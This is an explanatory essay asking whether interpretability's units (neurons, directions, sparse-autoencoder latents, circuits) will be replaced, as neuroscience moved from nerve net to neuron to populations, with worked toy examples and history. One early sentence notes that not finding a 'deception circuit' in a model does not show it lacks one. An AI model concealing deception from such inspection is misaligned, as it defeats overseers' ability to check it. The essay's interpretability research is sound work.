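# Will the units of AI interpretability be replaced, as neuroscience's were?

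## What a unit of explanation is, and which ones interpretability uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks by describing their internal parts and how those parts interact. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but nobody writes the resulting computation, which is arithmetic on millions or billions of learned numbers. To explain that arithmetic, a researcher first has to choose a kind of part to describe, such as single artificial neurons or patterns spread across a whole layer. A field's unit of explanation, or unit, is the kind of part it uses to describe and explain its system.

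Neuroscience's unit of explanation was first a continuous nerve net, then the separate nerve cell, then the single neuron as a carrier of meaning. The field later moved towards the joint activity of many neurons. Interpretability is much younger but has already moved away from its first unit. Will its current units also be replaced, and how would anyone notice that they should be?

The choice of unit matters because researchers make it before they measure anything. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even "unsupervised" methods, which assume less than others, rely on an assumption about which parts are worth studying, and that if this assumption is wrong, "our analyses will be doomed". By 2024 researchers were extracting millions of labelled parts from language models. If a network does not compute with parts of that kind, a catalogue of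 them may reflect the extraction tool more than the network. The danger is clearest in safety work, where *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that failing to find a "deception circuit" among the extracted parts does not show that the network lacks one.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain two kinds of large part, called components. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to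 a shared running total, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

An artificial neuron is one coordinate of an MLP's hidden layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons were an obvious first unit because a programmer can locate each one. Some vision models contain neurons that respond to curves and little else, but such specialized neurons are rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for a biological neuron that responds to combinations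 of several variables.

A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, such as "this text is Korean". It may correspond to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion in which the activations of many neurons rise and fall together. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input. Larger geometric units include subspaces and manifolds. A subspace is the set of all activations that can be built from a group of directions. A concept that varies continuously may trace a manifold, which is a curved line or surface. Researchers disagree about to what extent single directions are enough.

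### Two neurons, three features

Directions became popular largely because of one idea about polysemantic neurons. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it its first full statement and a model small enough to check by hand. The model squeezes a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

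h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the model gives to one feature, and b is a learned offset.

Suppose there are three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and only two hidden numbers to hold them. Give each feature an arrow of length one, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and set b to zero:

- academic citation: (1, 0)
- HTTP request: (−0.5, 0.87)
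- Korean text: (−0.5, −0.87)

When a citation is the only feature in the input, the hidden numbers are (1, 0). To read the features back, the model multiplies the hidden numbers by each arrow in turn and gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which occurs because the arrows are not at right angles. ReLU sets them to zero, so the output is exactly right. When a citation and an HTTP request occur together, the hidden numbers are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the model recovers both features at half strength. When all three features are present, the arrows cancel and the model recovers none of them. The scheme therefore works well only for sparse features, which are absent most of the time and so seldom occur together.

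The first hidden number rises for citations and falls for the other two features, while the second does not respond to citations. Neither number has a meaning that is easy to name, though each arrow does. Rotating all three arrows by the same angle changes how each hidden number responds to the features, but every reading stays the same and the model behaves identically. This is possible because no nonlinear function acts on the hidden numbers separately. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for layers where a nonlinear function does single out the axes. By that usage, the two hidden numbers are not quite neurons. The residual stream of a transformer also lacks a privileged basis. The hidden layer of an MLP has one, which makes its features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, though they often don't.

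Models can learn during training to represent features as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small models on five features of unequal importance with two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition for features of equal importance. With m hidden dimensions, up to m represented features can have perpendicular directions. Beyond m they must overlap, and the model may still drop some features before it reaches the stage of representing them all. Large layers can represent far more features with little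 overlap than a two-dimensional layer can, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition has been observed in toy models but remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bricken and colleagues show how a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Their example has a single on–off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise must split its prediction equally among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either of the first two features, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is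 ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Barez and colleagues add that other work has found polysemantic neurons even where there were enough neurons for every feature. Polysemantic neurons show that the neuron is an awkward unit, but it takes separate evidence to show that overlapping directions are the right replacement.

### Sparse autoencoders, and the gap between a latent and a feature

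In the toy example the arrows are known. In a real network the researcher sees only activations and has to work out the arrows from them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Write a for an activation. The encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is:

f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

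The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the entries' directions, which are the columns d₁, d₂, … of a matrix D:

â = b + Df = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes all activity, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers usually hold the columns of D to length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the f's and lengthening the d's to match.

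Each entry in an SAE's dictionary is called a latent. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from an MLP layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their detailed analysis concerns a run with 4,096. Experimenters therefore choose the number of parts when they set the dictionary's size. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that larger dictionaries split coarse latents into finer ones, and that experimenters have no principled way to choose between the results.

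The triangle of arrows shows how a latent can fail to match a feature. An SAE with three latents could rebuild every one-feature activation perfectly. But when a citation occurs together with an HTTP request, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and rebuilding it from the two separate arrows takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity. A fourth latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds it with 1. The loss is therefore lower with a latent for "citation with HTTP request", although the network was given only three features and has no separate use for the combination. This latent would activate in a clear set of cases and attract a sensible label, so a sensible label is not enough to show that a latent matches one of the network's features.

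For latents to serve as units of explanation, Bricken and colleagues ask that people be able to describe when a latent is active, that its effect on later layers fit the description, and that the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does. The effect on later layers is an independent check because SAE training doesn't use it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes SAEs as a correlational method whose latents still need causal tests. The most common causal test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. Another check is to repeat the training from a different seed, the random starting point of a run, and look for the same latents. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels alone are a poor guide, since automatic labelling methods can score well even on random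 structure.

### Rival meanings of "feature"

Much of the literature does not distinguish latents from features, and the meaning of "feature" varies from paper to paper. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" seemed too broad, and "any property that humans understand" would exclude anything a protein-folding network has discovered that chemists have not. They tentatively settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. A year later, Bricken and colleagues used "feature" to mean the direction itself. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts what it calls the technical meaning, a unit in the SAE's own layer, so every latent is a feature by definition. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the feature as the fundamental unit of neural network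 representations, which assumes an answer to the question of what the units are.

Joshi and colleagues count four uses of "feature" in interpretability alone (neuron, direction, dictionary element and node of a circuit). They choose a fifth, a subspace, and leave open whether any given subspace means anything. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature is a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and makes a causal difference to how the network handles it. "This SAE found 4,000 features" is true by definition if a feature is a latent, but it is a large empirical claim if a feature must make a causal difference.

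Williams and colleagues attribute the confusion to missing a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw. A representation's vehicle is the internal state that carries the information, such as a direction or a latent. Its content is the outside condition that the information is about, such as "Korean text". Keeping "feature" for the content, as in the definition given earlier, lets a researcher ask separately which properties a network represents and what kind of internal part carries them. Only the second question is about the unit, so a field could identify many contents correctly and still be wrong about their vehicles.

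### From neurons to circuits of latents

The preferred unit has changed quickly. Studies in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one by one and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Work on directions is at least as old: in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Directions became the dominant unit for language models only after superposition gave researchers a reason to distrust neurons, and from 2023 researchers could use SAEs to find directions in bulk.

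Researchers also described circuits, which are small subsets of a network's parts and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. In early examples the parts were whole attention heads, as in the circuit of Wang and colleagues (2023) for picking out the indirect object of a sentence. More recent circuits connect SAE latents, so each node comes with a label. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds two candidates, the geometry of activity across many neurons and the path that this activity follows over time. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* uses a product of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills, such as "dog" and "subject of the sentence". Some work from 2025 and 2026 has gone back to MLP neurons and found them more interpretable than their reputation suggested.

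In their survey, Mueller and colleagues point out that each move towards parts that are easier to label has also been a move towards parts that depend on the tool used to find them. Neurons and attention heads belong to the network, so a researcher can search through them without adding anything. Finding a direction that does not follow the axes requires an extra tool, such as a trained classifier or an SAE. Mueller and colleagues also criticise papers for often leaving their basic causal unit undefined, which makes it hard to judge whether easier labelling is worth the dependence on a tool.

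### What it would mean to lose a unit

The question "Is this the right unit?" combines several questions. In *Thinking About Neuron Doctrines*, McGuire (2025) shows that neuroscientists have used one name for claims that are not equivalent. The neuron doctrine of the late nineteenth century was mainly the structural claim that nervous tissue consists of separate cells, and it did not yet settle what each cell means. The single-neuron doctrine goes further and makes the individual neuron the unit of coding and computation, while according to the population doctrine that unit is the joint activity of many neurons. McGuire also distinguishes senses in which a unit may be fundamental. A unit is causally fundamental if it is the most important cause of the functions in question, and methodologically fundamental if research is best organised around it, whatever the causes turn out to be. A footnote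 adds an ontological sense, in which the fundamental unit is the smallest thing that still belongs to neuroscience and not to chemistry or physics.

In interpretability, then, calling something a unit can mean that the network is made of such things, that they cause its behaviour, or that they are convenient to study. The first is true of artificial neurons because engineers built the network from them, but that tells us little about the second. A unit can also be convenient to study without causing behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, may read a property off a layer with high accuracy. But Hu and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode linguistic properties their task does not require, and that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the property matters to behaviour. In their work on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some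 deep sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they leaned towards the first because similar features recurred in different models. Joshi and colleagues are more critical, and argue that much of the literature implicitly claims to describe what is really in the network but shows only that the description is useful.

The claims do depend on each other. Evidence that astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, help process information weakens the case for the neuron as the causal unit. McGuire observes that neuron-centred research may still be the best way to proceed. But its success depends partly on how the brain works, so there is a limit to how far a method can depart from the causes.

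Hu and colleagues propose treating the unit as a hypothesis and list three possible outcomes. The evidence may support the level at which the analysis began, lead the researcher to a more abstract one, or show that several levels each explain part of the mechanism. The second outcome covers two quite different losses, so it is better to distinguish four outcomes, which differ in how they would affect a catalogue of labelled parts.

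A field abandons a unit when it stops believing that the unit exists or explains anything, as neuroscience did with the continuous nerve net. It then drops the labels, although some findings may survive. Joshi and colleagues recall Poincaré's view that the entities a theory posits can change while the relations between them persist. The toy model is an example, since anyone who had found its three arrows could translate careful measurements of its two hidden numbers into statements about the arrows. A field demotes a unit when it finds that the unit is real but is part of something larger that provides the explanation, as an attention head is part of a circuit. It then keeps its catalogue of those units as a list of parts.

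The field may also keep a unit for some questions only. Williams and colleagues expect this to be normal, because they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. A unit that works for steering a model's output may be useless for understanding how the model generalises. On their view, a unit is wrong only in the sense that an available rival better supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Joshi and colleagues have some sympathy with judging units by use, but caution that without discipline this becomes "an excuse for vagueness", with researchers declaring success on easy tests. Finally, the field may refine a unit by keeping the same kind of part but identifying it more accurately. Newer SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents, instead of penalising their activity, are an attempt at this. They make the old dictionary obsolete but keep the latent as the unit.

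## From nerve net to nerve cell to single-neuron coding

The continuous nerve net is the clearest case of a unit that neuroscience abandoned. By the mid-nineteenth century, biologists accepted that plants and animals consist of cells, but nervous tissue looked like an exception. A typical nerve cell has several branching extensions called dendrites, which receive signals, and one longer extension, the axon, which carries signals away. Microscopists did not yet know this. *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* (DeFelipe, 2025) explains that, with the stains they had, they could see the cell body and the thick beginnings of its branches but could not follow a thin axon to its end.

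### The net and the stain

Joseph von Gerlach, an anatomist at Erlangen, thought that the branches joined up. With carmine and gold chloride, stains he had introduced, he saw a fine mesh in the grey matter and concluded that impulses travel from cell to cell through it. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* dates this proposal to 1871, while Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, cites a two-page paper of May 1872. His view became known as reticular theory, which held that the nervous system was one connected structure. Bock argues that the theory's supporters were not irrational, because they described what they saw and their stains did not reach the finest branches. *The influence of James and Darwin on Cajal and his research* adds that no observation of the time ruled the theory out.

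In 1873 Camillo Golgi, a physician at a hospital for chronic diseases near Milan, announced a much better stain. He hardened pieces of brain in potassium dichromate and then left them in a weak solution of silver nitrate. A few cells turned black, branches included, while their neighbours stayed invisible. The reaction marks only 1 to 5 per cent of the cells in view, for reasons still unknown. This is an advantage because following a cell's branches takes a thick slice, which would be unreadable if every cell turned black.

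Hardly anyone used the stain for the next fifteen years. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who made it famous, had read a few indifferent lines about it in a French manual and assumed it was not worth trying. He changed his mind when a colleague in Madrid showed him a good preparation, probably in 1887.

Golgi had already found that dendrites end freely, which was enough to reject Gerlach's version of the net, but he still believed in a net made of axon branches. In 1888 Cajal published a study of the bird cerebellum in which he reported that axons end freely too. He wrote that each nerve cell was a "physiologically absolutely autonomous canton" (quoted in translation in García-Lorenzo, Herreras and DeFelipe, 2025, *Cajal's legacy in the digital era*). By 1891 he had published more than thirty papers, covering many regions and species. That year the Berlin anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer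 reviewed the evidence and named the nerve cell the "neuron". Scheuerlein, Pape-Köhler and Köckerling (2021), in *Wilhelm Waldeyer*, write that his talent was for summarising and naming other people's ideas. Cajal complained that Waldeyer had merely popularised his work and invented a word.

### One fibre, two readings

Golgi and Cajal shared the Nobel Prize in 1906 and lectured in Stockholm on consecutive days. They disagreed even about the course of particular fibres. In the cerebellum, small star-shaped cells lie above large neurons called Purkinje cells and send axons down towards them. *The structure and connexions of neurons* (Ramón y Cajal, 1906) describes these axons as ending in a tight nest around the body of each Purkinje cell. *The neuron doctrine* (Golgi, 1906) reports that they only pass close to the Purkinje cells, then keep dividing until they merge into a network in the layer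 below. On Cajal's account the fibre leads from one cell to another, which makes the cell the natural unit, whereas Golgi thought the fibre lost its identity in a common structure he called a "nerve organ".

Golgi thought that the fibres in his network lay so close together that an impulse could cross from one to the next without any fusion, a subtler position than the one usually attributed to him. But he rejected the idea that each cell is independent. He had seen that a single fibre can connect with a vast number of cells, some of them far apart, and inferred that cells act in groups. His best example was the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where a whole layer of small cells sends its axons into one shared mesh. Cells could act in groups even if he was wrong about the anatomy of the mesh.

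The stain could not settle the dispute because a light microscope could not show whether two fibres touched or fused. It cannot separate points much closer than about 200 nanometres, and the gap at a typical junction between neurons is 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Where a black line stops, the fibre may have ended or the silver may have failed to go further. Golgi used this uncertainty to argue that anatomists assumed embryonic nerve cells were independent only because they could not prove a closer connection. Cajal answered that he had searched for fusions with several stains and had never found one as distinct as the free endings, but he conceded that some future stain might reveal filaments joining the neurons "as creepers attach the trees of tropical forests".

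Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, concludes that Golgi's stain, though crucial, cannot have triggered the change of unit from nerve net to nerve cell, since both sides used it. The sharpness of the pictures was not evidence for either unit, because it strengthened Golgi's belief in the net as much as Cajal's belief in the cell. SAE latents raise a similar problem when the main argument for them is that people find them easy to label.

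### What moved the field

Several methods with different weaknesses supported the case for separate cells. Bock credits three researchers with reaching the conclusion independently before Cajal published. In October 1886 Wilhelm His reported that the nervous system of the human embryo begins as a mass of independent cells. In January 1887 August Forel published a test that did not depend on seeing the junctions. He cut bundles of nerve fibres and found that only the cells those fibres belonged to degenerated, whereas in a continuous net one might expect the damage to spread. Fridtjof Nansen applied Golgi's stain to sea creatures and found no fusion that he considered beyond doubt.

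Cajal's advantage came largely from working on embryos and very young animals, in which the anatomy is simpler and there is less myelin, the sheath around axons that keeps the silver out. Functional evidence came later, from Charles Sherrington's studies of spinal reflexes. Sherrington, who named the junction the "synapse" in 1897, found that signals are delayed on the way, weak inputs add up, and one input can suppress another. Parker points out that these findings are easier to explain if the signal has to cross a boundary.

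Personal authority also mattered. Cajal took his slides to an anatomical congress in Berlin in October 1889. By one participant's account, he met only "smiles of incredulity" until he led Albert von Kölliker, the leading German histologist, to a microscope. Kölliker confirmed the findings within months and spread them through Europe.

Acceptance therefore came quickly, with only five years between His's report and Waldeyer's review, but certainty took much longer. In 1906 Golgi acknowledged that most physiologists and anatomists supported the neuron doctrine, but he also thought it was going out of favour. His doubt had some basis, because István Apáthy had described fine fibrils passing from cell to cell in worms, though Golgi declined to extend that result to vertebrates. *The Renaissance of the Neuron Doctrine* (Blazquez and Triarhou, 2012) describes an article that Cajal published seven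 months after their Nobel lectures, with a title announcing a renaissance of the doctrine. Cajal was still answering reticularists in 1933. Researchers with electron microscopes first saw the gap between neurons in the 1950s, some eighty years after Gerlach's paper and after both laureates had died.

### What the separate cell left over

*The dendritic spine story* notes that Sherrington himself discussed possible exceptions to the new unit, chiefly in invertebrates. The most important exception turned out to be the electrical synapse, where protein channels called gap junctions connect the interiors of two neurons and let current and small molecules pass directly between them. Edwin Furshpan and David Potter demonstrated electrical transmission between crayfish nerve cells in the late 1950s, the same decade that electron microscopy confirmed the gap at ordinary synapses. Electrical synapses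 have since been found to be fairly common in mammals, for example between the horizontal cells of the retina. Each coupled cell still has its own nucleus and nearly all of its own membrane, so gap junctions make neurons less independent but don't merge them into the net Gerlach proposed.

A true net does exist in a comb jelly, a gelatinous sea animal. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues used electron microscopy to show that the neurons in one of its nerve nets share a continuous membrane. Gerlach was wrong to think the vertebrate brain was arranged this way.

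Other parts of the doctrine needed correction too. Cajal held that signals enter a neuron through its dendrites and leave through its axon, but the granule cells of the olfactory bulb have no axon, and their dendrites both receive and send signals. In his last summary, Cajal called the neuron a unit in six respects: anatomical, genetic, functional, trophic (concerned with nourishment), nosological (concerned with disease) and electrophysiological. Scheuerlein and colleagues report that the genetic claim, which Waldeyer had also made, did not gain acceptance. In terms of the four outcomes distinguished earlier, neuroscientists abandoned the nerve net and then refined the concept of the neuron.

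The electron microscope did not disprove Golgi's claim that nerve cells act together. The gaps it revealed between nerve cells prove that the cells are separate, but they don't establish how many cells it takes to recognise a face.

### From separate cells to meaningful cells

That question belongs to the second change of unit, from the neuron doctrine to the single-neuron doctrine. Cajal's claims about function concerned the route and direction of impulses, not what an impulse stands for. His anatomy didn't suggest one meaning per cell either. He observed that a single granule cell of the cerebellum can affect many Purkinje cells, and he thought that side branches of the Purkinje axons serve to "associate in a dynamic ensemble" the neurons of an area. Being a separate unit also doesn't imply having a meaning, as the two hidden numbers of the toy network showed.

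The idea that individual neurons have such meanings grew out of recordings from one cell at a time. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian recorded from single sensory nerve fibres and found that all the impulses in a fibre are about the same size, and that a stronger stimulus produces more of them per second. In 1938 Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve and mapped each fibre's receptive field, the patch of the retina where light affects that fibre's activity. On this evidence, a neuron's activity could still have meant little more than "there is light here" or "the light here has changed".

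In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues made the bolder claim that the cells carrying signals out of the frog's retina fall into classes, each most responsive to a particular pattern in space and time. One class responded best to small dark moving objects, and people soon began to speak of "bug detectors". Engineers working on pattern recognition already called this kind of operation feature extraction. Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had worked on the same cells, recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969) that at first neither he nor Hartline believed much of the report.

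David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied the method to the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. For some time they projected spots of light and got little response. Then, as they slid a glass slide into the projector, a cell began to fire vigorously in response to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge. In papers from 1959 onwards they described cells that fire for a bar or edge at a particular angle, fire less as it turns away from that angle, and often stop at right angles to it.

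In 1962 Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain this. The cells that supply the visual cortex have small round receptive fields. If several of them with fields in a row all connect to one cortical cell, a bar lying along the row will excite them together and make the cortical cell fire strongly, while a bar across the row will excite only one or two. They called this cortical cell a simple cell. A complex cell could then combine several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places, and would respond to that angle anywhere within a larger area. The scheme mattered for the choice of unit because it showed how the meaning of a neuron's firing might become more specific from one neuron to the next, so that a neuron for an object, reached after enough further steps, no longer seemed absurd.

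Charles Gross and colleagues found something like this in the temporal lobe of monkeys. None of their usual stimuli excited one neuron, but it responded strongly when somebody waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next twelve hours testing it with paper cut-outs. No simple physical measure explained why some shapes excited the cell more than others, but the most effective shapes were those that looked to the experimenters most like the shadow of a monkey's hand. By the early 1980s Gross's group and others had described face cells, neurons that respond more to faces than to the other objects tested, and less when the parts of the face are jumbled.

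By then the idea already had a mocking name, the "grandmother cell", which came to mean a neuron that responds only to one particular person or thing. The name comes from a story Lettvin told in a lecture around 1969, in which a surgeon removes every cell that responds to a patient's mother, so that the patient loses the idea of her, and then moves on to grandmothers. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967 under the name "gnostic unit". The theory allows many copies of each cell, so losing a few need not destroy the percept.

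### Barlow's five dogmas

Barlow gave the single-neuron doctrine its fullest statement in a paper of 1972, *Single Units and Sensation*, whose subtitle asks whether there could be "a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology". He set out five propositions and called them dogmas. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the first, and the set runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand nervous function one has to look at interactions between cells, and not at anything larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on the organised pattern of these interactions.
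2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the smallest possible number of active neurons.
3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire. Experience and development together match trigger features to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those "symbolized by a word".
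5. A high rate of firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Cajal could have accepted the first dogma. The fourth and fifth are new because they claim that each cell represents something and that its firing rate has a meaning. *Neurobiological reduction* (Parker, 2022) describes two philosophical positions also called the "neuron doctrine". In the trivial version, neurons implement mental processes but psychology keeps its own explanations, while in the radical version the properties of neurons explain those processes. Barlow was close to the radical version when he called single neurons "the prime movers" of mental operations and objected to treating their activity as a noisy sign of some more basic process.

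Barlow thought that a few active cells, out of many high-level ones, together represent a whole experience, rather than a single cell. He called these cells "cardinal" cells, in contrast to the one "pontifical" neuron that Sherrington had earlier imagined, and rejected, at the top of the hierarchy. His position therefore lies between a grandmother cell and a code in which every neuron takes part. Rolls and Tovee (1995), who recorded from the temporal visual cortex, still presented the matter as an open choice between cells that each stand for a particular object, fully distributed representations, and sparse ensembles. They cited Barlow's paper for the first option, although his few active cardinal cells have something in common with the third.

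The second dogma resembles the training objective of an SAE. But Barlow proposed economy as a hypothesis about the brain, and recordings could provide evidence against it. An SAE has economy built into its loss function, so finding that its latents are rarely active is no evidence that the network itself uses such a code.

By 1972, recordings had shown beyond doubt that many neurons respond selectively, but not that the rest of the brain uses each neuron's signal separately. An orientation-selective cell responds to a range of angles, and its firing also depends on contrast, so a faint bar at the preferred angle can produce the same rate as a strong bar at a slightly different one. The fifth dogma would require the cell's rate to indicate certainty about the angle. The rate alone cannot do this, though a comparison with other cells might resolve the ambiguity.

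The recording method also favoured the single-neuron view. Golgi's stain had favoured neither the nerve net nor the nerve cell, but an electrode that records one neuron at a time can hardly reveal a code carried by many neurons at once. An experimenter who spends hours looking for the stimulus that makes a cell respond most strongly will usually find one, whether or not the brain uses the cell to detect it.

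### The cortical column, a unit that never settled

Similar recordings also suggested a larger unit. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle described neurons in the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch and body position. When he pushed an electrode straight down from the surface, the neurons at successive depths tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus, such as movement of the hairs or pressure on deep tissue, and to roughly the same part of the body. When the electrode went in at a slant, the kind of stimulus that neurons responded to changed abruptly along the way. He proposed that a narrow vertical column of cells running through the layers of the cortex was an "elementary unit of organization".

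Hubel and Wiesel found a comparable arrangement in the visual cortex. Cells above and below one another responded best to the same angle, and that angle shifted as the electrode moved sideways. Cells also clustered by which eye drove them more strongly, forming what became known as ocular dominance columns. In the 1970s Hubel and Wiesel combined the two patterns into a "hypercolumn", a block of monkey cortex about a millimetre across with cells for every angle and both eyes. If the whole cortex consisted of repeated blocks like this, anyone who understood one block would understand much of the cortex.

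The column proved hard to define. Preferred angle changes gradually over much of the visual cortex, so an orientation column often has no natural edge and its width depends on how much variation the researcher allows. Columns defined by angle and columns defined by eye also follow different maps, so one neuron belongs to several columns at once. Some mammals lack orientation columns. In 2005 Kenichi Ohki and colleagues imaged hundreds of neurons at a time in the visual cortex of rats and found many cells tuned to orientation, but neighbouring cells preferred unrelated angles, so a neuron can evidently be selective without being part of a column.

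In the same year, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed half a century of this work in *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Their strongest evidence concerned ocular dominance columns, which some species lack and which vary widely even among squirrel monkeys. Nobody had found a visual ability that depended on them. Horton and Adams accepted that the clustering is real but concluded that the column had failed as a unifying principle for the cortex. This does not quite prove that columns do nothing, since a structure could save wiring or help development without having an effect that a vision test would detect.

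In 2010, Nuno da Costa and Kevan Martin proposed replacing the column with a "canonical circuit", a repeated pattern of connections between types of cell. They pointed out that nobody had ever seen the anatomy of a column, only a regularity in recordings. The column remains in use where the anatomy supports it. In the part of the mouse cortex that serves the whiskers, each large whisker has its own visible cluster of cells, and researchers still treat the column as a natural unit.

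## The turn to neural populations, and what survived of the single neuron

A population, which later became an alternative to the single neuron as a unit of study, is a set of cells whose joint activity carries information or drives behaviour. Unlike the cells in a column, they don't have to sit together. Neuroscientists turned to populations partly because studying neurons one at a time had worked much better in some parts of the brain than in others. Experimenters could usually say what made a cell fire in the early visual cortex, but this was harder in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, and in association areas, which combine information from the senses, memory and current goals.

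Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, review the difficulties. A motor neuron's firing may correlate with the hand's path and speed, muscle force and the torque at a joint, and these correlations change over time. When Meister and colleagues trained macaques to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, the build-up of evidence was visible only in the combined activity of many cells, although individual neurons in part of the parietal cortex had been thought to add up evidence before a decision. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, cite several studies in which the code for an item in short-term memory changed during the delay, though in others it was fairly stable. On the older account, certain neurons hold the item in mind by continuing to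 fire, so the code should stay the same throughout.

None of this refuted the single-neuron doctrine, because its defenders could reply that nobody had yet found the right variable for those cells. An alternative had existed since 1949, when the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that the basic unit was the "cell assembly", a group of connected neurons whose activity reverberates. But neuroscientists lacked a case in which a group of neurons explained something that its individual members did not.

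### The population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published the best-known early case in 1986. They trained rhesus monkeys to hold a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. Each target was 12.5 centimetres away, in a different direction in three-dimensional space. They recorded from 282 neurons in the arm area of one monkey's motor cortex, one neuron at a time. In 224 of them (79 per cent), the firing rate followed a simple curve:

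rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the rate around which the cell's firing varies, and k is the size of the variation. A cosine falls slowly near its peak, so a movement 20 degrees from the preferred direction reduces the cosine by only 6 per cent. The experimenters found no cells that responded to just one or two neighbouring directions, yet the monkeys could aim their arms precisely.

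A two-dimensional example with four cells shows how broadly tuned cells can together specify a direction precisely. The cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and each fires at 20 + 20 cos θ spikes per second, where θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction.

| Cell's preferred direction | Rate for a 30° movement | Change from 20 | Rate for a 150° movement |
|---|---|---|---|
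| 0° | 37.3 | +17.3 | 2.7 |
| 90° | 30 | +10 | 30 |
| 180° | 2.7 | −17.3 | 37.3 |
| 270° | 10 | −10 | 10 |

The 90° cell fires at 30 spikes per second for both movements, so its firing rate alone can't distinguish them. To combine the cells, each one is represented by an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's change from 20 spikes per second, and a negative change reverses the arrow. For the 30° movement, the 0° and 180° cells together contribute 17.3 + 17.3 = 34.6 to the right, and the other two contribute 10 + 10 = 20 upwards, so the sum of the arrows points to 30°. For the 150° movement, the horizontal part changes sign and the sum points to 150°. Georgopoulos and his colleagues called this sum the population vector.

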